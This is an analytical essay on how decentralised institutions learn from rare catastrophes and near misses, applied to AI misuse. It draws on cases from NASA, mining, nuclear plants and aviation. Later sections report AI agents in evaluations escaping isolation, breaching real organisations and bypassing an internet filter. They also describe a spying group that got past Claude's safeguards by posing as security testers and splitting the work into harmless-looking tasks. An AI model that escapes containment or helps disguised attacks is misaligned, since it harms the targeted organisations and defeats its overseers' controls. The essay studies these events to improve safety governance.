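In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission. Vaughan recounts that even after the accident, the programme's manager held up a large piece of foam and discounted it as the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

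Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report, so its agreement with her book is not independent confirmation. Her account is also at risk of hindsight bias. No complicated machine works exactly as its designers intended, and engineers have to accept some deviations. The two shuttles are famous because the accepted deviation was deadly, while harmless deviations are rarely written about. Her theory explains well how people can come to accept a danger without anyone deciding to be reckless, but they can't use it to identify in advance which deviations to worry about.

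NASA's history also counts against the idea that a single authority would avoid these mistakes. The agency ran the shuttle without a domestic rival, and its managers still put schedules first. The board blamed part of this on constraints from the White House and Congress. With only one agency, there was also no second shuttle programme that might have kept the original standard and shown that it could be met.

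### What one disaster teaches, and for how long

A single disaster can support many lessons. Starbuck (2009), in *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, writes that people see many peculiarities and outside influences in a rare event, which makes organisations less likely to learn from it. People also fall back on wishful thinking and prior beliefs, or play to an audience. He thinks prior beliefs matter most, because people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. *Experiencing the Improbable* similarly describes people interpreting a rare event through the features that stand out to them. After an AI-assisted attack, a developer might blame a weak filter, the police an extremist group they had failed to watch, and a regulator a missing licence, and all three could be right.

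Organisations can still learn from disasters, and American coal mines provide unusually good evidence of this. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) analysed fatal accidents at these mines from 1983 to 2006. BYU News reports the main figures in *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. The data covered 938 fatal incidents and 20,864 mines. In the two years after a fatal accident, the same mine was about 85% less likely to have another. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident made a fatal one only 7% less likely, and that effect lasted only a year.

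Madsen could not establish exactly how the mines learned or why they forgot, but he pointed out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those at the mine during an accident would still be there five years later. An organisation can also lose the lessons of a disaster it still remembers vividly. After Challenger, NASA hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures. According to UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016), the lessons faded as deadlines became more important again.

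The mines also learned from one another's disasters. A fatal accident at one mine made further fatal accidents at any American mine about 2.5 to 3% less likely. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year for as long as it lasted. A single mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years, so even an 85% drop in its own risk prevents only about a hundredth of an accident. These estimates are rough because the effects of many accidents overlap, but they suggest that learning from others' accidents may prevent far more accidents than learning from one's own.

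This supports Ostrom's argument, with two qualifications. First, the effect at other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation, so central regulation may have contributed as much as copying between mines. Second, the industry had a fatal accident about every nine days, so new accidents renewed the lessons of earlier ones as they faded. If misuse catastrophes came fifty years apart and their lessons faded at the same rate as in a single mine, each would prevent only about as much risk as normally builds up in three years. That would lower the long-run rate of catastrophes by only about 6%.

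### The rules that followed two attacks

Deliberate attacks raise a further problem because the next attacker can do something different. In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The next month, Japan's parliament passed a law against making or possessing sarin and similar substances. Later laws increased supervision of religious organisations and of groups that had committed mass murder.

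The cult behind the sarin attack had also tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody became ill. Japan's first rules addressed the sarin attack, which had worked, although the failed anthrax attack pointed to a danger that might have been greater. Japan did not introduce broad controls on possessing dangerous pathogens until it amended its infectious disease law in 2006.

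In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Postal Service installed anthrax detectors in its mail-processing centres, and a 2002 law required laboratories to register any listed pathogens or toxins they held and required the government to check the people who had access to them. In 2008, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. An expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

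The government spent seven years responding to the attack without knowing what kind of attacker was behind it. If the FBI was right that it was Ivins, he already had lawful access, and a check for criminal convictions would probably not have stopped him. In 2012, regulators added reviews of the character and reliability of people who handle the most dangerous agents. Meanwhile, spending on biological defence had increased the number of people with the kind of access Ivins had.

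One way to judge such rules is to change one detail of the attack and ask whether they would still help.

| Rule | A different weapon | A different route | A different kind of attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's 1995 sarin law | Only similar chemicals | Yes | Yes |
| Anthrax detectors for the mail | No | No | Yes |
| US registration and checks, 2002 | Only listed agents | Yes | Not an insider with a clean record |
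| US reliability reviews, 2012 | Only the most dangerous listed agents | Yes | Only people in laboratories |

The registration law addressed a general risk much better than the mail detectors did, because it covered dozens of agents, including many that no attacker had used. Narrow rules can also be worthwhile, since a successful attack may inspire imitators. But none of these rules would do much about a new, unlisted pathogen that an attacker had designed with an AI system. The absence of a similar attack since 2001 also doesn't show which rules worked, for the same statistical reasons that make any clean record hard to interpret.

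### When different centres can resist a false lesson

Defenders of polycentric governance can reply that many centres are less likely than one to settle on a single wrong lesson. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021), in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, studied how four actors tried to learn from the 1994 sinking of the ferry Estonia in the Baltic Sea, which killed more than 850 people. They distinguish valid lessons, which help people to understand, predict and control events, from reliable ones, which are public, stable and shared. A lesson can therefore be widely shared but wrong, or correct but accepted by few people. The actors' lessons were sometimes both valid and reliable, but more often only partly so. Rerup and Zbaracki do not treat this as a failure, because the actors took different aspects of the disaster into account and the conflict between them was essential to effective learning.

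For AI misuse, this is a good reason to run several separate investigations. If nine developers respond to an attack by blocking the attacker's exact requests, and a tenth starts checking who its customers are, the tenth may have found the better protection. It cannot protect everybody, since the next attacker can still go to the other nine. But it keeps in use an alternative that the others can copy when their own fix fails.

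The argument holds only if the centres interpret the event separately. This is hard after a notorious attack, when they all face the same newspapers and legislators and can most easily satisfy them with the same visible fix. Separate interpretation also depends on who interprets the event inside each centre. Beck and Plowman (2009), in *The Role of Middle Managers in Animating and Guiding Organizational Interpretation*, use the Columbia disaster to show the harm done when middle managers have no meaningful part in interpreting unusual events. If ten companies leave interpretation to chief executives who have all read the same report, they may produce only one interpretation.

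The reply fails when competition makes a centre lose money or customers for being right too early. In the earlier example, a strict centre pays 8 more each year than its lax rivals. With ten such rivals, the first catastrophe among them would take ten years on average to occur. If the strict centre lost a tenth of its customers each year, it would have only 35% left by then. Its investors might well have replaced the rule, or the managers, long before that. The variety needed to correct the false lesson would then have disappeared before a catastrophe showed that the lesson was false.

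Centres that don't sell anything can maintain an unpopular position for longer. A publicly funded testing institute does not lose customers when it disagrees with everyone else, although a government can cut its budget. Strict rules do not bankrupt a state, but states do compete for investment. So the reply is stronger for public bodies than for developers.

Competition could favour the strict centre if banks, hospitals or insurers were willing to pay for safety, but they would need some way to recognise it before a catastrophe. A hospital comparing two developers can see their prices, how often they refuse legitimate requests and whether anyone has used their models in an attack. The lax developer will probably charge less, refuse fewer legitimate requests and have no worse a record of attacks.

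## Near misses and precursors as evidence

A hospital comparing two AI developers learns little from knowing that nobody has yet used either developer's models in an attack. It would learn more from knowing how often attackers had got partway. Suppose someone gets a model to help him with a pathogen and fails only because a DNA company refuses his order. This is a near miss, because a remaining safeguard stopped an event that could have become a disaster. It is also a precursor, an observable event that lies on the causal path to a disaster and happens more often than the disaster. Precursors also include more routine steps, such as opening an account under a false name.

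### Learning from one event or none

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two strategies organisations use to learn when they have experienced very few events: getting more out of the events that did happen, and simulating events that did not.

An organisation can learn more from one event by dividing it into smaller ones. An attack that a developer might log as a single failure contains dozens of smaller events, such as the first refusal the attacker received, his second account, and a reviewer's decision to look at the conversation and move on. Investigators can judge each of these without waiting for another attack. They can also collect several interpretations, since a chemist, a fraud investigator and the engineer who wrote the filter will notice different things in the same log. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All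 Operations* (2022) recommends both methods to airlines, which now have so few accidents that they cannot learn much from accidents alone.

People can simulate experience by studying near-histories, which are events that almost happened, and hypothetical histories, which they construct themselves. The reasoning is that what happened was only one of many possible outcomes. If an attempt had a 30% chance of killing thousands of people and failed, a record of near-histories would include that 30% risk, which a count of deaths would miss.

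March and colleagues warn that these methods do not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival. A more detailed description of an event supports more explanations of it, and nobody can check a hypothetical history against what happened. Near misses are also ambiguous. A near collision between two aircraft is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them. Dillon and Tinsley found at NASA that people tend to treat a near miss as a success.

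Data on ordinary operations can correct some of these mistakes. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of two air traffic sectors, Blue and Red. Climbs and descents account for a larger share of incidents in Blue (70%) than in Red (50%), but only in Red do they have a higher incident rate than level flight. Aircraft spend 70% of their time climbing or descending in Blue and only 10% in Red, so an hour of climbing or descending produces nine times as many incidents as an hour of level flight in Red, and the same number in Blue. Similarly, a developer that traces half its near misses to university accounts should find out how much of its traffic comes from universities before it restricts them.

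### What a count of precursors can measure

Precursors matter for polycentric learning mainly because there are more of them. Their relation to catastrophes is

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that the remaining safeguards fail.

Suppose all the centres together record 40 precursors a year, each a case in which somebody gets dangerous help from a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all the remaining barriers to catastrophe. The catastrophe rate is then 40 × 1/1,000 = 0.04, or 4% a year.

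If half the centres adopt a rule that halves their precursors, together they record 10 a year while the other half still record 20, for a total of 30. Detecting a halving takes about 71 events, by the same calculation as for catastrophes, so the centres could detect it in about 2.4 years, compared with about 2,400 years if they waited for 71 catastrophes.

This works for comparing rules, but it does not show how high the catastrophe rate is. Four clean years at 40 precursors a year give 160 precursors without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance that the remaining safeguards fail after a precursor could still be as high as 3/160, or 1.9%. At 40 precursors a year, that allows up to 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same bound that four clean years give without counting precursors. To show from the record alone that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, the centres would need 3,000 precursors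 without a catastrophe, which would take 75 years.

People therefore have to build the estimate from its parts. They might judge that DNA companies miss one dangerous order in ten, that one attacker in ten could do the laboratory work, and that the police would overlook one such attacker in ten. If the three are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. But if 1% of cases involve something that defeats all three at once, such as an insider with his own laboratory, the chance is at least ten times higher and the catastrophe rate is at least 40% a year. Deliberate tests can supply some of these figures.

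The comparison also assumes that the new rule does not change the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. This is reasonable for a broken pump, which does not adapt to changes in the valve behind it, but it is a poor assumption for attackers, who can adapt. Suppose that 36 of the 40 precursors come from amateurs with no chance of success, and four come from skilled groups with a 1% chance each. The new filter stops 20 of the amateurs. The skilled groups then study the remaining safeguards and raise their chance to 3% each.

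| | Precursors a year | Average chance that one becomes a catastrophe | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 |
| After the filter stops 20 amateurs | 20 | 1 in 500 | 0.04 |
| After the skilled groups adapt | 20 | 1 in 167 | 0.12 |

The filter has halved the precursors, and every centre has good evidence of this. But it has prevented no catastrophes, and the attackers' adjustment has tripled the risk. The count can also fall because attackers have moved to where nobody records precursors. If the four skilled groups switched to a downloaded model, the centres would record 16 precursors a year, all harmless, and the danger would be the same as before.

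### Weighing events at nuclear plants

One response is to rate precursors by severity as well as count them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 through its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, in which analysts rank events at power plants by how close each came to damaging a reactor core. If a plant loses its outside power, they take that loss as given and calculate the chance that the diesel generators, pumps and operators would also have failed. If inspectors find that a generator has been broken for three months, analysts calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million.

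According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. They added a tenth, a generator failure for which the plant had filed no such report. The scoring does not always match first impressions. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve while the backup was out for maintenance, and the plant lost both trains of a cooling system. He reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event fell below the precursor threshold. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, a faulty generator, unreliable for 96 days, counted as a precursor for both reactors.

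Weighting precursors by risk makes a large difference. The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them carried about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. A reform that prevented half of the other 72 would have cut the count by nearly half, but the total risk by less than a fifth.

The total of 74 is the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter takes the lack of any significant increase as a sign that oversight remains effective, though generator failures in the latest three years equalled the programme's record. The low total is consistent with that view, but the United States also has fewer reactors than it had in 1990, and the programme has no group of unsupervised plants for comparison. The programme clearly helps regulators and operators identify which events deserve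 attention before a core melts.

Analysts can do these calculations because pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, and because a plant's design fixes most of the paths from one failure to the next. Nobody has a comparable model of the path from a dangerous answer to a pandemic, and an attacker can choose the path. AI developers could still copy the simpler habit of recording which safeguards were left in each near miss. A request that only one reviewer caught should count for more than fifty that the filter blocked immediately.

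The industry also learned that a good analysis doesn't help other plants unless it reaches them. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not heard the lesson from Davis-Besse and made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

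Later in 1979, the plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects event reports from every US plant, works out which events matter and sends the lessons to all operators. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but chief executives hear one another's grades at a closed meeting, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. This gives managers a reason to act on lessons their own engineers may already have learned.

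James Ellis, then INPO's head, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and the typical number had since fallen to zero. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO. INPO also had the unusual advantage that plant owners believed another accident anywhere could close all their plants, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers may share some of this fear, but they also compete for the same customers, which the owners of American nuclear plants mostly did not.

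### Pilots who report themselves

Aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. In December 1974, after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The United pilots told their company, but airlines had no system for sharing such warnings with one another.

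The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976. Its main design choice was to separate the people who read reports from the people who punish violations. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days avoids a fine or licence suspension, though the regulator can still record a violation. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

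According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter. They then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and destroy the original. Some reports go into a public database without identifying details. If a report describes a hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it, but NASA can't order a repair. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA says its system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

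By the end of 2023, people had sent in 2,068,784 reports, and the analysts had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280. These figures show that people will report near misses in large numbers when it is safe to do so. It is harder to show how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and radar improved over the same decades. Regulators also responded to the TWA crash by requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

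The number of reports doesn't measure the precursor rate either. Pilots and others sent NASA's system about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying didn't become 22 times as dangerous. Reports can rise because there are more hazards, more flights or more trust in the system. A system like this is therefore better at discovering a hazard than at measuring how common it is. Similarly, if one AI developer reports 50 near misses and another reports two, the first may just be more honest. Before centres can use the formula to compare their rules, they need to look equally hard for precursors and count the same things.

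### Which failures teach the most

Airlines also provide evidence on what makes events instructive. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety with the index −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

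Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in this variety was associated with about 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.1. Repeated errors of one type helped much less, reducing later errors of the same type only in accidents with a single cause.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan a possible explanation. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Either accident alone would have been easy to blame on the people involved. Only the contrast between them led the airline to notice that everyone was hurrying because the company cared so much about leaving on time. Airlines with more varied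 experience also had fewer pilot errors later. This fits the idea that they looked beyond the pilot, though the pilots themselves may have learned more.

The benefit of variety applied mainly to specialist airlines, which flew few types of aircraft. Generalists seemed to learn from the rest of the industry instead. An AI developer whose model does many different tasks is more like a generalist, so it might learn more from other developers' near misses than from its own. This is only an analogy, but it favours sharing near misses. The airlines could also learn from one another because the federal National Transportation Safety Board investigated accidents and published its findings.

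Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. A centre that has seen only success may therefore have learned very little from it, even over many years.

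In *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Morgan reports Madsen's suggestion to draw lessons from smaller, cheaper mistakes. But the coal mines in Madsen's earlier study learned much less from minor accidents than from fatal ones. Small failures are survivable, but they may not frighten anyone enough to change the rules. Managers can also argue about whether a near miss was a failure at all, whereas a failed rocket launch is unmistakable. Unless somebody is responsible for following up near misses, an organisation will probably learn much less from them than from disasters.

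### Sagan's objection

The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that even this would be enough. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, he examined close calls with American nuclear weapons and found that the military had often failed to learn from them, even though a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. The operators had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the simulated attack for a real one. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system in Colorado, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. In both cases other people checked and found no missiles, but a simulation could still be mistaken for a real attack seventeen years after the first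 false alarm.

Sagan's explanation is as much political as technical. Officers who report a close call may harm their careers, and commanders who investigate one have an interest in what the investigation finds. Secrecy keeps the lesson from other units. Haunschild and Sullivan cite Sagan's point that blaming an individual ends the inquiry, because people assume the problem has gone once the organisation has replaced that person. They also cite his finding that the military continued several practices during nuclear alerts after the missile crisis had shown them to be dangerous. Sagan argues that even adding safeguards, the usual remedy, can fail, because each new one makes the system more complicated and gives it another way to go wrong.

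No accidental nuclear war has happened, and people caught both false alarms in time, so the remaining safeguards worked on those occasions. But a few dozen successes are too few to show that the safeguards would work 999 times out of 1,000.

Sagan's criticism applies most strongly when the same body has the near miss, investigates it in secret and decides whom to blame. NASA's reporting system avoids this arrangement, and INPO partly avoids it by sending in staff from rival companies. Independent centres therefore have an advantage over a single command if they can see one another's near misses. But an AI developer that investigates its own near misses in secret, shortly before a product launch, is much closer to Sagan's nuclear commands than to the airlines.

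### A spying campaign as a precursor

In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions. The operators had claimed to be doing legitimate security testing and had split the job into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic closed their accounts and informed the victims and the authorities.

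This campaign was deliberate misuse, but it fell far short of mass harm. It counts as a precursor to a misuse catastrophe because a group that wanted to destroy systems could get access in the same way. Three things helped prevent a catastrophe. The group apparently wanted information, and spies prefer their victims' computers to keep running. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, which slowed the operators down. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught them. Only the monitoring was designed as a safeguard. The next group may want something else, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, so the chance that a similar campaign ends in catastrophe has probably changed since 2025.

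The case has several plausible and compatible interpretations, each of which suggests a different change. Anthropic can say that its detection worked, though a critic can say that it worked only after the group had broken in. Someone who runs a bank might conclude that customers who claim to be security testers should have to prove it.

The group could instead have used a model with published weights, in which case there would have been no accounts to close and perhaps no report. Known precursors therefore come disproportionately from centres that monitor their customers. A developer with nothing to report may have strong safeguards or weak monitoring.

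The lesson took about two months to reach the public, and some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details they needed to check their own systems. A detailed account of how someone got past an AI model's safeguards may help the next attacker, a risk airlines don't face when they publish how a crew misread a chart. Developers therefore need a private channel for details as well as a public one for general lessons.

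### Agents that attacked real targets

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into the systems of real organisations. Nobody asked the agents to do this, so these events were accidents rather than misuse. They are still a useful test of whether one centre learns from another, because several developers run similar cyber tests and should want to avoid the same accident.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to the Anadolu news agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, according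 to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This was another failure of containment, though nothing suggests that the agent broke into anything.

| Event | Happened | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
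| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent gets round an internet filter | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

The gap between April and the end of July matters most for learning. If Anthropic had found and shared its first breach within a month, OpenAI would have had a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face, much as TWA's pilots would have had one from United. A reporting system helps only with events that somebody has noticed, so it could not have provided this warning if Anthropic did not yet know about the breach.

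Hugging Face's disclosure may have led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks later, though the dates alone cannot prove a connection. OpenAI responded to the incidents by pausing some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for a time. But September's event shows that OpenAI had not solved the general problem of containing its agents, even after a public investigation of its own accident.

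OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the security company Irregular for cyber evaluations. A shared contractor can pass on a lesson faster than a published report can, because the same engineers set up tests for both customers. For the same reason, a mistake in the contractor's methods could become a common cause of failure at otherwise unconnected companies.

### What the law asks developers to report

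Governments have begun to require incident reports. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems.

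| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models; members of the public may also report | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Largely the same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights; the code adds serious security breaches |
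| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Near misses | Only the cases of deception | Largely the same as in California | Not by themselves, but the code asks for related near misses in a report on a serious incident |
| Who sees the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them on | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

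California can share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The text of SB 53, reproduced by Sidley, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will instead write an anonymized yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Other developers may therefore learn that an incident happened but not enough about it to fix the same weakness.

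These laws mostly collect information about harm that has already happened. California counts harm from a catastrophic risk only above a threshold, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. GTG-1002 killed nobody, and its known effects were far below a billion dollars, so California's law would apparently not have required Anthropic to report it. A case in which someone got working instructions for a pathogen but failed to buy the DNA would not count either. By contrast, US aviation rules define an incident as an event that "affects or could affect the safety of operations", so they include near misses.

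New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident, which would have included the theft of a model or a critical failure of its controls if the event clearly raised the risk of grave harm. Amendments finalised in 2026 largely replaced that definition with California's list. A shared definition makes compliance easier and the reports comparable, but both states will now miss any precursors that the list omits.

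A narrow definition of a near miss is reasonable because users try to get around filters all the time, and an office that received every attempt would learn little. NASA handles more than 100,000 reports a year, but it employs experienced analysts and has had nearly fifty years to work out what matters. A sensible legal test for AI might cover only events in which an attacker got past at least one major safeguard and few others remained. That test would have covered GTG-1002 without covering every blocked request.

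The person or company that reports also lacks protection. California can fine a developer that breaks the law, including its duty to report, but it offers nothing like the immunity a pilot gets for admitting an honest mistake. A developer unsure whether it must report an event has to weigh a possible fine for staying silent against the lawsuits and bad publicity a report may bring. If it can argue that the event falls outside the definition, its lawyers will probably advise it not to report it.

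## Tests, exercises and trials as evidence

A government can measure how often DNA companies miss dangerous orders by placing disguised ones itself and counting how many the companies agree to fill. Suppose the usual screening method misses 10% of such orders and a new method misses 5%. Telling the two methods apart would take about 430 test orders for each, by the same statistical standard that would require 71 catastrophes. The companies would miss about 65 of the 860 test orders, but these misses would hurt nobody, and the comparison could be finished in a few months.

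Tests, exercises and trials provide indirect evidence about catastrophe risk, meaning evidence that does not come from catastrophes. For the part of the problem they cover, they restore three of the premises behind Ostrom's argument. Testers can produce results as often as they choose. People can trace those results to rules because testers randomly assign screening methods to orders, whereas a real attacker would look for the laxest company. And a failure normally does no harm outside the test.

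Tests have to be set up carefully to keep failures inside them. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Some of its later evaluations were misconfigured and led to the break-ins of 2026.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

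The participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus here was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

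The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This result doesn't suggest that chatbots helped, but it is only weak evidence that they didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with chatbots and 18.8% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

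Results on smaller steps were more informative. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people in the chatbot group than in the other group reached that stage. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is suggestive at best. The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

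A trial like this can help estimate one link in the chain from precursor to catastrophe. In the earlier example, one attacker in ten could do the laboratory work, and the catastrophe rate was 4% a year. In the pooled model, the improvement on the three core tasks together is a factor of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If the one in ten described attackers without chatbots, and everything else stayed the same, the rate with chatbots would be 5.3% a year, with a plausible range of 2.8% to 9.4%. That range is wide, but it comes from measurement rather than guesswork. The trial did not measure the other links in the chain, and it supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

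### Attacks on a simulated network

The biology trial measured how much models could help people in mid-2025, and a similar study of hacking shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people capture-the-flag challenges and chatbots from August 2025. Even with eight hours, novices and fairly technical users almost never solved the harder challenges, and the benefit of AI was not statistically significant. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents available in April 2026 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, and that the whole set cost less than $20. A person only had to type simple requests and occasionally restart a stuck process.

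A ministry that had relied on the first study would have been badly wrong within a year. The lesson may apply only partly to biology, because a software agent can run its own code but needs a person to handle cells.

Besides single puzzles, Britain's AI Security Institute uses "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a model that fails to finish still gets a score. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

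In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

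With only ten attempts, a gap as large as three against six would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the size of that improvement is uncertain. The average number of steps is more useful for comparisons, because every attempt counts towards it.

The simulated company was also an easy target. The attacker starts with access to an undefended network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The AI Security Institute therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But performance was still improving when the models reached their computing limit, so an attacker who could afford more computing might get further. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that tests of peak ability give defenders too little information,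 and that measuring ability at a given cost would give them more. RAND's $20 figure is useful in this way because it shows that cost will not keep amateurs out.

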